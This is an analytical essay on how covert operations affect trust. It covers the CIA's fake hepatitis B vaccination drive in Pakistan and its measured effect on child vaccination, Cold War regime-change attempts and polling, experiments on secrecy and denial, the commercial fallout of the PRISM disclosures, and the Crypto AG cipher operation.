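Surveys can show that people distrust a foreign government, but seldom what they do about it. Pakistan offers unusually good evidence of what people did. In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), America's foreign intelligence service, had used a vaccination drive as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. *In Vaccines We Trust?*, a paper by the economists Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), uses children's vaccination records to estimate how parents responded.

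### From the ruse to the killings

In the summer of 2010, the CIA began to suspect that bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted proof before sending troops into a partner country, so it planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston that year. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the purpose. Pakistan's health authorities knew nothing about the plan.

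The team began giving hepatitis B vaccine in March 2011, starting in a poor part of the city to make the drive look more authentic, according to the *Guardian* story that exposed the operation (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2011). A few weeks later it moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. A nurse allegedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American special forces killed bin Laden in May, and the *Guardian* published its story on 11 July. Afridi later received a 33-year prison sentence. As far as anyone knows, the vaccine itself was safe.

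The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, had campaigned against vaccination for years. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traces the campaign to 2006, when the cleric Maulana Fazlullah used his illegal radio station to call polio vaccination a plot to make Muslims impotent. His faction also called it Western espionage long before the CIA's drive. His side agreed to stop opposing vaccination in peace deals with the provincial government in 2007 and 2008, but resumed its campaign as fighting with the army continued.

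The exposure of the ruse gave the Taliban a real case to cite against vaccination workers. In June 2012 Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a Taliban commander in the tribal district of North Waziristan, banned polio vaccination there until the United States stopped its drone strikes. His pamphlet cited Afridi as evidence that polio workers could be spies. Another faction announced a similar ban in South Waziristan a week later. According to Summers and Morrison in *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*, a quarter of a million children in the tribal areas lost access to the vaccine.

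Attacks on vaccination teams began that July. In December 2012 militants killed at least nine polio workers in Karachi and the north-west. There had been virtually no attacks on polio workers in 2010 or 2011, but by August 2014 the Combating Terrorism Center put the death toll at at least 56, mostly female health workers and the people guarding them.

### How the study works

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a large government household survey. Their sample has 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, none older than two at the time of the interview. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the first dose on the child's vaccination card. The sample covers districts with 97% of Pakistan's population, but not the tribal areas, where the Taliban imposed many of their bans.

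The study first divided children by date of birth. Most parents who vaccinate against polio do so in the first three months of a child's life. A child born in January 2011 had passed that age before the *Guardian* story, while a child born that August was born after it. The main comparison leaves out children born from March to June 2011, who fall in between. Children receive the measles vaccine at about nine months, so the measles comparison leaves out a whole year of births.

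A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the ruse with everything else that changed in Pakistan. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in more exposed places with the change in less exposed ones. Nobody had recorded which parents heard the Taliban's propaganda. As a substitute, the study uses each district's vote in 2008 for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban, on the reasoning that parents in its strongholds were more likely to hear the propaganda and believe it. The coalition won only 3% of the national vote, but more than 20% in some districts. In simplified form, the equation is

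vaccinated = β × (born after exposure × Islamist support) + district + month of birth + age at interview + other controls

The district term removes lasting differences between places, such as remoteness, and the month-of-birth term removes changes that affected the whole country. β is then the extra change in vaccination for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average district) of Islamist support. For example, if vaccination fell by 1 percentage point in a district with little Islamist support and by 12.6 points in a district two standard deviations higher, β would be −5.8 points, which is the study's actual estimate for polio.

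### A fall of 12%, 20% or 39%

The table shows the estimated fall in first doses for each standard deviation of Islamist support.

| Vaccine | Children with the dose on their card | Fall, in points | Fall, as a share of column 2 | Boys, in points | Girls, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 | about 14% | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 | about 12% | 3.9 | 7.0 |
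| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 | about 20% | 4.2 | 6.6 |

These are the declines of 12% to 20% in the working paper's abstract. The percentage decline is largest for measles mainly because fewer children had that vaccine to begin with, so a similar fall in percentage points is a larger share. The journal version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), reports declines of 23% to 39%, comparing a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support with one at the 10th. The working paper gives these figures too. They describe the same effect across about two standard deviations of support instead of one, so the percentages roughly double. The estimates did grow between drafts, however. An earlier version by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2017) put the decline at 9% to 13% per standard deviation.

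In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age were similar before and after the ruse was exposed, so the results don't show that vaccination fell by 39% in Pakistan as a whole. The study could also miss a loss of trust that was equally large everywhere, because the month-of-birth term would remove it. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for polio of about 2 to 10 points.

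Vaccination rates fell about 3 points more for girls than for boys for the first two vaccines in the table. The gap for measles was similar but not statistically significant. The larger drop among girls fits the rumour that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, and girls in particular. News of a spy posing as a vaccinator gave parents no reason to keep the vaccine from daughters more than sons, so the Taliban's older claims probably gained credibility along with the accusation of spying.

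The evidence on disease is weaker. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year for each standard deviation of Islamist support, nearly double the average. But they had only four years of data. They had to count all of 2011 as after the story broke, although it broke in July. The only later year in their data was 2014, and by then militants had been killing vaccinators for two years.

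### How distrust reached people who had done nothing wrong

The CIA's ruse mostly damaged Pakistan's vaccination programme, which had no part in it. Distrust spread from one vaccine in one city to three other vaccines across many districts, and apparently to medicine in general. For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, parents with a sick child became about 6 percentage points less likely to consult a hospital, clinic or official health worker. Before giving birth, mothers became about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a traditional birth attendant. The Pakistani government also ordered Save the Children's foreign staff to leave the country. Summers and Morrison note that these staff had no role in the ruse and were supporting more than 200,000 children.

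Once parents knew that one vaccination drive had been a cover for the CIA, they had some reason to think it a little more likely that later vaccinators were part of another ruse. They could not tell a genuine vaccinator from a fake one, and even Afridi's own staff didn't know they were working for the CIA. A parent who thought another ruse very unlikely might still refuse the vaccine, because missing a dose seems harmless on the day and the supposed danger was sterilisation.

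The Taliban made the damage worse. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann model parents as updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a version with invented numbers shows how the two influences combine. Suppose that parents start out 80% confident in vaccines and health workers, which is odds of 4 to 1. News of the ruse is twice as likely if their confidence is misplaced, so it halves the odds. Parents also think there is a probability q that the Taliban are honest. Honest Taliban say what they believe and are right 80% of the time, while dishonest Taliban condemn vaccines whatever the truth. After hearing both the news and the Taliban's warning, the parents' odds are

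4 × ½ × (1 − 0.8q) / (1 − 0.2q)

| Parents' confidence | They ignore the Taliban (q = 0) | They mostly believe the Taliban (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exposure | 80% | 58% |
| After the exposure | 67% | 41% |

If parents vaccinate their children whenever they are more than 50% confident, they refuse only if they both believe the Taliban's propaganda and hear about the ruse. The real effect was probably larger than in this example, because the Taliban had been accusing vaccinators of spying for years and the exposure of the ruse made the Taliban look honest.

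Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found some evidence that propaganda mattered more than the news itself. Vaccination fell more where people got their news from informal sources such as religious leaders and relatives than where they followed the mainstream media, which covered the ruse widely but generally supported vaccination. If the bare facts had put parents off, the fall should have been largest where people followed the mainstream media. Vaccination also fell more where many people both relied on religious leaders for news and supported the Taliban. The data on news sources and Taliban support come from a 2013 survey, however, so the events themselves may have changed some people's answers.

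### Other explanations for the fall

Difference-in-differences can mislead if vaccination rates in Islamist districts were already changing differently from those elsewhere. For children born too early for the exposure to matter, the estimates stay around zero with no trend, and they do not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.69 for polio, 0.21 for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and 0.19 for measles). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the main polio series has only 14 months of such births and the measles series six, and a longer series is noisier. Allowing for differences in mothers' education reduces the polio estimate from 5.8 to 4.4 points, so education may explain some of the gap but not most.

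The effect of the ruse is harder to separate from the effects of other things America did. The raid that killed bin Laden came only two months before the ruse was exposed, and both the raid and drone strikes could have angered the same districts. Vaccination fell more where more people had heard of the drone strikes. The study treats having heard of them as a sign of exposure to Taliban propaganda, but these people may simply have been angry about the strikes. Vaccination also fell more among girls, which favours propaganda about vaccines as the explanation, since anger at America would not obviously lead parents to treat daughters differently from sons.

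Violence against vaccinators is another possible explanation, because frightened vaccinators may have stayed at home. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann respond that their main sample stops with births in July 2012, when the attacks were just beginning. This is a strong argument for polio, since children born before April 2012 had already passed the usual age for a first dose. It is weaker for measles, because children born from October 2011 onwards reached nine months, the usual age for a first measles dose, only after the attacks had started.

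Official records show no difference between districts in how the number or scope of vaccination drives changed, and accounting for these changes barely alters the study's estimates. But the records cover drives and the number of children targeted, so they would not reveal a vaccinator who skipped a dangerous street. Vaccinators had no obvious reason to skip girls more than boys, which again points to parents. Parents may also have feared reprisals, but a district's record of Taliban fighting predicted little of the fall once the study accounted for Islamist support.

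The study also relied on vaccination cards, which may omit some doses. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had not received the polio vaccine, and the share was even lower in the later wave of the survey. The researchers had good reason to distrust these answers, since parents often misremember and may not want to admit refusing. But most Pakistani children get their vaccines in door-to-door drives, and some may have received polio drops that nobody recorded on a card. The study is therefore better evidence of a fall in recorded vaccination than of how many children had no protection.

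The researchers followed the effect for a fairly short time. Children born in the year after the ruse was exposed had clearly lower vaccination rates, but the effect was smaller for those born after mid-2012. This is further evidence against violence as the main cause, because attacks were getting worse by then. It may also mean that efforts to win parents back were working. From mid-2012, vaccinators recruited local religious leaders and carried books and videos of religious rulings in favour of vaccines, but the study did not test whether this caused the recovery. The study found evidence of recovery within about two years, while research on medical abuse at Tuskegee and in colonial Africa found effects lasting generations. Even so, children born around the time of the exposure stayed less vaccinated.

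### The 2014 pledge

In January 2013 the deans of 12 leading American schools of public health asked President Obama to assure the public that the ruse would not be repeated. The White House replied in May 2014. According to Newswise, its letter said that the CIA's director had ordered the agency to make "no operational use of vaccination programs", including their workers, and not to seek or exploit DNA collected through them. The policy applied worldwide to both Americans and foreigners.

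The director had set this policy in August 2013, but the public didn't hear of it for nine months, so it could not reassure parents during that time. The policy was also narrower than what the deans had wanted. They had objected to mixing covert activities with humanitarian and public health programmes in general, but the pledge covered only vaccination, so a CIA officer could still pose as another kind of aid worker without breaking it. Nobody outside the government could easily check whether the agency was complying.

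The government did not apologise either. According to iNFOnews' *After polio outbreaks, CIA promises never again to use vaccination programs*, neither the letter nor the agency's comments included an admission of error. In the CIA's May 2014 statement, a spokesperson said the aim was to dispel a "canard" that militants had used to justify attacks on vaccinators. He also said that militants had been attacking aid workers in Pakistan for years before the bin Laden raid. There were almost no attacks on polio workers in 2010 and 2011, but he was speaking of aid workers in general, so this does not contradict him. Still, it was odd to call the militants' claim a canard without admitting that it had been true in Abbottabad.

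The Taliban's earlier conditions for supporting polio drives provide a rough test of what the American pledge could do. In April 2013 their spokesman said they would support the drives if someone guaranteed that America was not using them for spying and proved that the drops were Islamic. Later that year a senior cleric whom many regarded as the Taliban's spiritual leader ruled in favour of vaccination. The American pledge then addressed the condition about spying, but the killings continued. National Geographic (2015) shows a vaccinator whom the Taliban shot in Quetta in November 2014 and another whom they murdered in December.

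Eurasia Review's *Pakistan* counts 18 deaths of polio workers and their guards in 2013, 39 in 2014, 12 in 2015, 13 in 2016 and none in 2017. Attacks then resumed, killing between five and eight people a year from 2018 to 2020. Polio cases fell from 328 in 2014 to 38 by October 2015, according to the International Crisis Group. The group partly credits the vaccination of families who fled army operations in the tribal areas, including North Waziristan, where Gul Bahadur had banned the vaccine.

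The timing is consistent with the pledge having contributed to these improvements, but the army's campaign against the Taliban is a more obvious cause of both. To isolate the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know which parents had heard of it and whether they believed it. Pakistani mothers had little reason to believe an agency that had lied about the last vaccination drive, and they were more likely to listen to their own clerics.

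## What covert overthrows and election interference did to trust in the United States

The vaccination ruse in Pakistan was one operation in one city, but during the Cold War the United States secretly tried to replace foreign governments dozens of times, and many of the people affected eventually found out. The record of these attempts covers decades, but it has much more on how governments behaved afterwards than on what ordinary people thought.

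### Counting the attempts

The fullest list of American attempts at regime change is in *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018), which covers coups, assassinations, secret aid to dissidents and meddling in elections. According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke found 64 covert and 6 overt attempts between 1947 and 1989. She counts an attempt as covert if Washington did not publicly acknowledge its role, so the list can include operations that were widely known.

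She counts an attempt as a success if the side America backed took power, which happened in 25 of the 64 covert cases (39%). *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Denison 2020) gives a success rate of 66% for overt attempts, but there were only six, so one different result would move the figure by 17 points. Covert attempts to unseat military rivals did worst, and the first eighteen all failed. Attempts to keep a friendly or neighbouring country from drifting away from the United States succeeded about half the time.

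Most of the operations did not stay secret. In 1949 the CIA began trying to overthrow the communist government of Albania, and Denison quotes the official in charge, Frank Wisner, complaining that anyone in the region with an interest in Albania knew all the relevant details. One of O'Rourke's reviewers, Jon Lindsay, points out that a government fighting for survival has every reason to publicise a plot against it. But the list may overstate how often secrecy fails, because it can't include operations that nobody has discovered.

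Attempts to overthrow a government rarely improved US relations with the target country. Over the following decade, governments that the United States had installed were just as likely to get into a military dispute with it as governments it had left alone. They also didn't vote with it more often at the United Nations or trade with it more. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to get into a military dispute with the United States, and their policies moved further from what it wanted. O'Rourke, quoted in the Mises Institute's magazine, The Austrian, says the failed attempts soured relations that were already bad, because America's role in most of them became known.

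The figures are also hard to interpret because the United States mostly plotted against governments it was already quarrelling with, and the ones that survived included some of its strongest enemies. Albania would probably have opposed the United States in the 1950s without any plot. The harm inside the target countries could also have damaged America's reputation. Denison reports that a civil war occurred within ten years in roughly 40% of the covert cases and a mass killing by the government in more than 55%, although unstable countries were also more likely to be targeted.

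### Iran in 1953

In 1951 Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry, and Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil and persuaded the United States to help remove him. The CIA paid for propaganda against Mosaddegh, recruited army officers and politicians, and pressed the shah, Iran's monarch, to dismiss him. A first attempt failed in mid-August 1953 and the shah fled abroad. On 19 August, crowds and army units brought down the government. The shah returned and ruled for another 25 years, increasingly as an autocrat. Historians still argue about how far the CIA, rather than Mosaddegh's Iranian opponents, was responsible for the second attempt.

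Iranians learned of the American role in the 1953 coup gradually. Mosaddegh's supporters suspected it at once, and in 1954 an American magazine, the *Saturday Evening Post*, described the CIA's part. The US government admitted nothing for decades. When a reporter asked President Carter about the coup in 1980, he called it "ancient history". Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged in 2000 that the United States had played a significant role, and in 2013 the CIA released documents confirming that it had directed the coup. By then, Iranians already believed most of what was officially confirmed.

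The 1953 coup in Iran mattered most in 1979. A revolution drove out the shah early that year, and in October the United States admitted him for cancer treatment. He was dying, but few Iranian revolutionaries believed that treatment was the real reason. On 4 November students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. Many of the students said they feared a repeat of 1953, when the shah had also fled and American agents working from the embassy had helped bring him back.

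Iran's later distrust of the United States also had causes other than the 1953 coup. The United States armed the shah for a quarter of a century and helped set up his secret police. After the revolution it supported Iraq in its war against Iran, and in 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of this followed from the coup, which tied Washington to the shah, but much of it did not. No one surveyed Iranians well enough before 1979 to separate their anger about the coup from their anger about the secret police.

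Most Iranians alive today were born after the revolution, so they know about the coup from their families, schools and state media. Their government cites it as proof of American hostility, although several leading clerics had turned against Mosaddegh by 1953 and Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, disliked him. After the revolution, Tehran's main avenue briefly carried Mosaddegh's name before the new government renamed it after a Shia holy figure. Iran's rulers evidently invoke the coup because it is politically useful, not because they admire Mosaddegh, but the story is true, which is partly why it works as propaganda.

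### Iranian opinion before and after 2018

Iranians' opinion of the United States also changed because of a public decision, President Trump's withdrawal in May 2018 from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Under the agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was complying.

*Trump's regime change fantasies never stood a chance*, from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, combines 15 of the center's polls of Iranians from 2014 to 2024. The share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 26.5% before the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal to 14.3% afterwards. Those who remained favourable were more supportive of diplomacy than other Iranians and paid more attention to the harm sanctions did to people, but they were also surprisingly nationalistic about security.

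Memories of 1953 can't explain this drop, since the coup was equally well known before and after 2018, though they may have made Iranians readier to see the withdrawal as typical American behaviour. The broken promise is a more likely cause, but it came with harsh new sanctions, and in 2020 the United States killed Iran's best-known general, Qassem Soleimani. Unlike the Pakistani study, this comparison has no group of people who were less affected, so it can't show how much of the 12-point fall the broken promise itself caused.

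A favourable opinion is also not quite the same as trust, which a poll in the late summer of 2021 came closer to measuring. Responsible Statecraft's *Poll* (2021) reports falling support for the nuclear agreement and overwhelming scepticism about whether the United States could be trusted. Joe Biden was president by then and wanted to revive the agreement, but Iranians had become disillusioned with him too. Many apparently doubted that one president could bind the next, and a new president could not reassure them about that.

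Iranians may hide their opinions from pollsters, so CISSM tested for this with a list experiment. The share expecting Iran's system of government to change was only slightly higher in the experiment than when interviewers asked directly, according to *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?*, an article on the Antiwar.com blog. This suggests little concealment on that question, but dissidents may refuse to take part. CISSM also added mobile numbers to one wave in 2023 to check whether the type of phone mattered. CISSM (2025) reports only two statistically significant differences, across all the questions, between people reached by landline and by mobile.

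Other polls have had very different results. JNS's *Amid war and persecution Iranians remain hungry for change*, an opinion column from July 2026, cites a survey in which 44% of Iranians approved of Trump. Such a large gap can hardly be due only to people liking a president more than his country. The Maryland researchers argue in Responsible Statecraft that some surveys of Iranians rely on volunteers from narrow groups, such as one VPN provider's customers.

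Events have since made Iranian distrust of the United States even harder to interpret. In January 2026, Trump told Iranian protesters that help was on its way, and the United States and Israel began a military campaign just over a month later. By August, the United States was focusing its diplomacy on bringing the same government back to negotiations (Berman, 2026). Iranians could now distrust the United States because it bombed their country or because it left their rulers in power, and a poll that measures only their overall opinion would not distinguish between these reasons.

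### Chile, Italy and France

In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to stop Salvador Allende, a socialist, from becoming president of Chile. When that failed, the agency spent three years funding his opponents, until General Augusto Pinochet overthrew him in September 1973. Newspapers exposed the operation a year later. In 1975 a Senate committee published a detailed account of it, having found no evidence that the CIA took a direct part in the 1973 coup. In a 1974 poll, 69% of Americans said that what their government had done in Chile was wrong.

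No comparable poll of Chileans exists from that time, but Chile's later conduct differed greatly from Iran's. In 2003 the government of Ricardo Lagos, the first socialist president since Allende, signed a free trade agreement with the United States. It hadn't forgotten the coup, but it had good economic reasons to sign, and by 1988 Washington had changed sides and was supporting Chileans who campaigned to vote Pinochet out. The early admission may have helped too, although one case can't establish that.

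According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, the vast majority of successful covert interventions took place in countries that were already American allies, and were meant to keep them from breaking away. In France and Italy, the CIA secretly supported political parties to keep communists out of power. Both countries stayed close to the United States even after the support became known.

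The French and Italian cases seriously challenge the idea that exposure always ruins relations. However, the CIA was helping parties that millions of French and Italian voters already supported, and those voters also wanted American money and protection. They had much less to resent than supporters of Mosaddegh or Allende. French and Italian communists presumably took a different view, but they weren't in government.

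Election interference hasn't reliably brought such results elsewhere. Denison cites research by Dov Levin, which found that interference makes the favoured side more likely to win but tends to make the country less democratic and does not lead to closer relations. In Guyana, Forbes Burnham reportedly used vote-rigging techniques he had learned from the CIA to win later elections and turn the country into a dictatorship.

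### What Americans think of secret operations

A government planning a covert operation also has to consider how its own citizens would react if they found out. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* tested this in November 2018 with three experiments, each on about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about a foreign dictator or a civil war and a US government plan to intervene. Some read that the government had told the public about the operation, and others that the government had kept it completely secret. They rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had worked and rated their approval again.

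| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money and weapons, or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Troops, sometimes against public opinion | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Experts say secrecy gives no advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Americans disliked secrecy, especially when it served no purpose. But once they knew the outcome, success mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy, depending on the statistical model. To check whether the order of the information had exaggerated the effect of success, Myrick repeated the first experiment with all the information presented at once and found that secrecy had an even smaller effect.

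Chile does not fit this pattern well, because most Americans disapproved even though Allende fell. Myrick's participants read about a repressive dictator or a dangerous war, whereas Allende had won an election. They also read that no Americans had died but many civilians had, and success still raised approval by more than a point. People in the country concerned would surely give those deaths more weight. Only 39% of covert attempts succeeded during the Cold War, so a president cannot rely on success to excuse an operation.

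Americans' support for election interference also depends on its purpose. In late 2022, researchers asked Americans about interfering in imaginary foreign elections. In the first of three experiments, with 1,515 adults, support was about 13 percentage points higher when the aim was to prevent atrocities than when it was to stop an ally from becoming an opponent. When the victims were Muslim rather than Christian, support was 11 points lower among Christians and 9 points higher among non-Christians.

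In the second experiment, with 1,000 people, interference to protect American leadership in a region was unpopular, though a more serious threat to that leadership raised support by about 7 points. In the third, about 830 people said when, if ever, the United States should intervene. About 30% accepted interference before the vote if the purpose was to prevent atrocities, compared with 26% if it was to protect American businesses and jobs and 20% if it was to protect American leadership. For every purpose, the most popular answer was not to intervene at all. Secretly encouraging a coup was the least popular method.

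Americans can therefore forgive an operation for reasons that would mean little to its targets. A foreign public that learns of American interference has no particular reason to believe the US government's stated motives, and a Muslim public might notice that Americans' forgiveness depends on who suffers.

### Denials that nobody should believe

States often deny operations even when the evidence of their involvement is obvious. Russia denied for over a year that its soldiers were fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, and the United States long refused to acknowledge its drone strikes in Pakistan. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) call such actions "nominally covert" and test whether denying them has any benefit.

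Researchers ran three experiments in which Americans read that a foreign navy had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. All participants saw evidence of who was responsible. Half then read that the country had admitted the attack, and the other half read that it had denied it. Participants rated possible responses, from public condemnation to war, and the researchers combined these ratings into a 100-point scale of support for escalation.

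When Iran was the attacker, a denial lowered support for escalation by about 14 points among 954 participants. When the attacker was Qatar, a friendlier country, a denial lowered support by about 20 points among 477 participants. In the third experiment, 492 people read much stronger evidence against Iran, including satellite images and eyewitness reports, and the effect shrank to about 3 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect of a Russian denial in an earlier experiment about an explosion at a NATO base.

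Denials worked mainly by creating doubt about who was responsible. In the first experiment, this doubt accounted for roughly a third of the effect, less worry about looking weak for about a fifth, and feeling less insulted for a tenth. In the third experiment, a denial made people less certain that Iran was responsible, despite all the evidence.

The participants were citizens of the world's strongest military power, imagining an attack by a much weaker one. As Bloch and McManus acknowledge, a denial would probably make less difference to demands for retaliation in a country that could not retaliate anyway. They did not ask how much people would trust the attacker afterwards.

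Trust could fall sharply even where a denial prevents a war, because people need much more certainty to support an attack than to become wary. Suppose people think a foreign power is 70% likely to have been behind an operation, but don't retaliate because they would want to be 90% sure first. If they would be 80% confident in the power's good conduct knowing it was innocent, and only 20% confident knowing it was guilty, their trust is now 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%. Proof of guilt would lower it to 20%.

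Proof of a covert operation also shows that the state lied about it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the operation shows a lack of benevolence and the denial shows a lack of integrity, which affects how people judge the state's later promises on unrelated subjects. Qatar's denial worked better than Iran's because it was more believable, so a trusted state may have the most to lose when its denial is disproved. When officials confirm an operation several decades later, hardly anyone still wants to retaliate, but people also learn how long the government was willing to keep denying it.

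## What spying through technology firms and arms inspectors did to trust in them

The CIA worked directly against the governments of Iran and Chile, but in other operations American intelligence worked through a supplier or an inspection agency that its targets had chosen to rely on. Anyone who learns of such an operation has to reconsider whether to trust the organisation as well as the state that used it, even though the organisation may have known nothing about it.

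### PRISM and the forecasts

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, gave journalists thousands of its secret documents. Some described PRISM, a programme for obtaining emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The law let the government demand this data when its targets were foreigners abroad, and the companies had to keep the demands secret. The companies said they had handed over only what the law required, and denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers. In October The Washington Post, citing Snowden's documents, reported that the agency had also tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Both companies said they had never agreed to the tapping.

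Cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet, seemed to have the most to lose. Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, estimated that American cloud firms would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, started from a forecast that these firms' share of the foreign market would fall from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016 even without the disclosures. His low estimate of the losses assumed that the disclosures would cut the 2016 share to 65%, and his high estimate assumed 55%. He expected foreign customers to spend $113.9 billion that year, so every 10 points of lost share would cost American firms about $11.4 billion.

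Castro admitted that his data were thin. He relied mainly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, from the first weeks after the disclosures. Among respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the research company Forrester, estimated that the loss could be as high as $180 billion, or a quarter of IT service providers' revenue. By June 2015, according to Fortune (2015), ITIF also thought the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but it gave no new figure.

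### What the customers did

Forrester later asked 1,668 technology and business decision-makers outside the United States whether security concerns had made their company halt or reduce spending on American internet services in the past year. The Register's *Snowden didn't scare many out of US clouds says Forrester* (2015) reports that 26% said yes. Of the 427 people Forrester then asked why their firms had cut spending, only 34% cited fear of spying by intelligence agencies. Others mentioned local laws or preferred a domestic supplier.

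SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015) multiplies the two percentages to get the figure in its headline. The Register doubts this method because the nature of the samples isn't clear. However, 427 is about 26% of 1,668, so the second group was probably everyone who had said yes, and 9% is a reasonable estimate. "Dump" is too strong, because companies that only trimmed their spending were also counted.

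In the same survey, 53% said they would not trust American companies with any critical business data. At least 27% of respondents distrusted American suppliers that much but had not cut spending on them, even if every firm that did cut spending was among the 53%. Such firms could still use an American service for ordinary files and keep critical ones elsewhere, since respondents kept, on average, only about a third of their data in the cloud.

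After the survey, Forrester decided that the early forecasts, including its own, had been too high. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* gives a three-year loss of $47 billion and calls the damage "overblown". That is still more than Castro's worst case, but Forrester included outsourcing as well as cloud services, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both are also estimates, because nobody can count lost sales.

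Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) shows that European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed roughly there since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70% of the European market. In Castro's worst case, all American firms together would have held 55% of the foreign market by 2016.

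The comparison is rough because Synergy's figures start four years after Snowden's disclosures and cover only Europe, and American firms might have done even better without the disclosures. But European suppliers were the obvious alternative for European customers worried about spying. Those suppliers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so they grew much more slowly than the American firms.

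Other polls of buyers suggested a different outcome. In one survey after the disclosures, 97% of technology managers in Britain, France and Germany said they would prefer a European cloud provider, according to Digital News Asia's *Cloud adoption shaken by Snowden revelations*. But 92% of American managers also wanted to keep their services at home, and they did not face the particular problem that foreign buyers had with American law. Most of the European preference may therefore have been an ordinary preference for nearby suppliers. Only 31% of managers across the survey's five countries said they were moving data to a provider on their own continent or in a similar location they thought safe.

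### Law, location and encryption

Customers did change how they bought cloud services, and both they and the cloud companies took precautions that made it safer to stay. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that in the same survey 52% of respondents were checking suppliers more thoroughly than ever, and 38% had changed their conditions for buying cloud services. In Forrester's survey, more than 90% said the leak had led to more use of encryption. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links that the NSA had tapped, and cloud companies increasingly let customers control the keys to their own data.

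The biggest legal reaction came in Europe. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. The complaint reached the EU's Court of Justice, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbour, an agreement that thousands of American companies used to receive Europeans' data. The court struck down its replacement in 2020, again because of American surveillance law, and a third agreement followed in 2023. After both rulings, many companies kept sending data under standard contracts. The rulings created a lot of legal work, but they didn't drive American firms out of Europe.

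Governments and customers also became more interested in where companies kept data. From 2015 Russia required companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, which protected it somewhat from the NSA but made it much easier for Russia's security services to reach. Microsoft tried a more careful arrangement in Germany, where a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data so that Microsoft could not hand it over on its own. This was close to what worried customers had said they wanted, but in 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service, saying that keeping it separate limited what it could offer.

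The American government did less to reassure foreigners. President Obama extended some privacy protections to people abroad in January 2014, but the main reform Congress passed in 2015 ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and left PRISM in place. Foreign customers who had worried about the law in 2013 had nearly as much reason to worry two years later, and their best protection was still their own encryption.

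### Crypto AG

From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) describes the operation, drawing on internal CIA and BND histories. The company sold to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read the messages. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

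The agencies hid the flaws well. A rigged cipher had to pass the usual statistical tests, and its weakness had to look like human error to anyone who found it. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto equipment had helped the British in the Falklands War. The company's scientific adviser, who was secretly working for the agencies, flew to Buenos Aires and said the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler. He said the main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying it.

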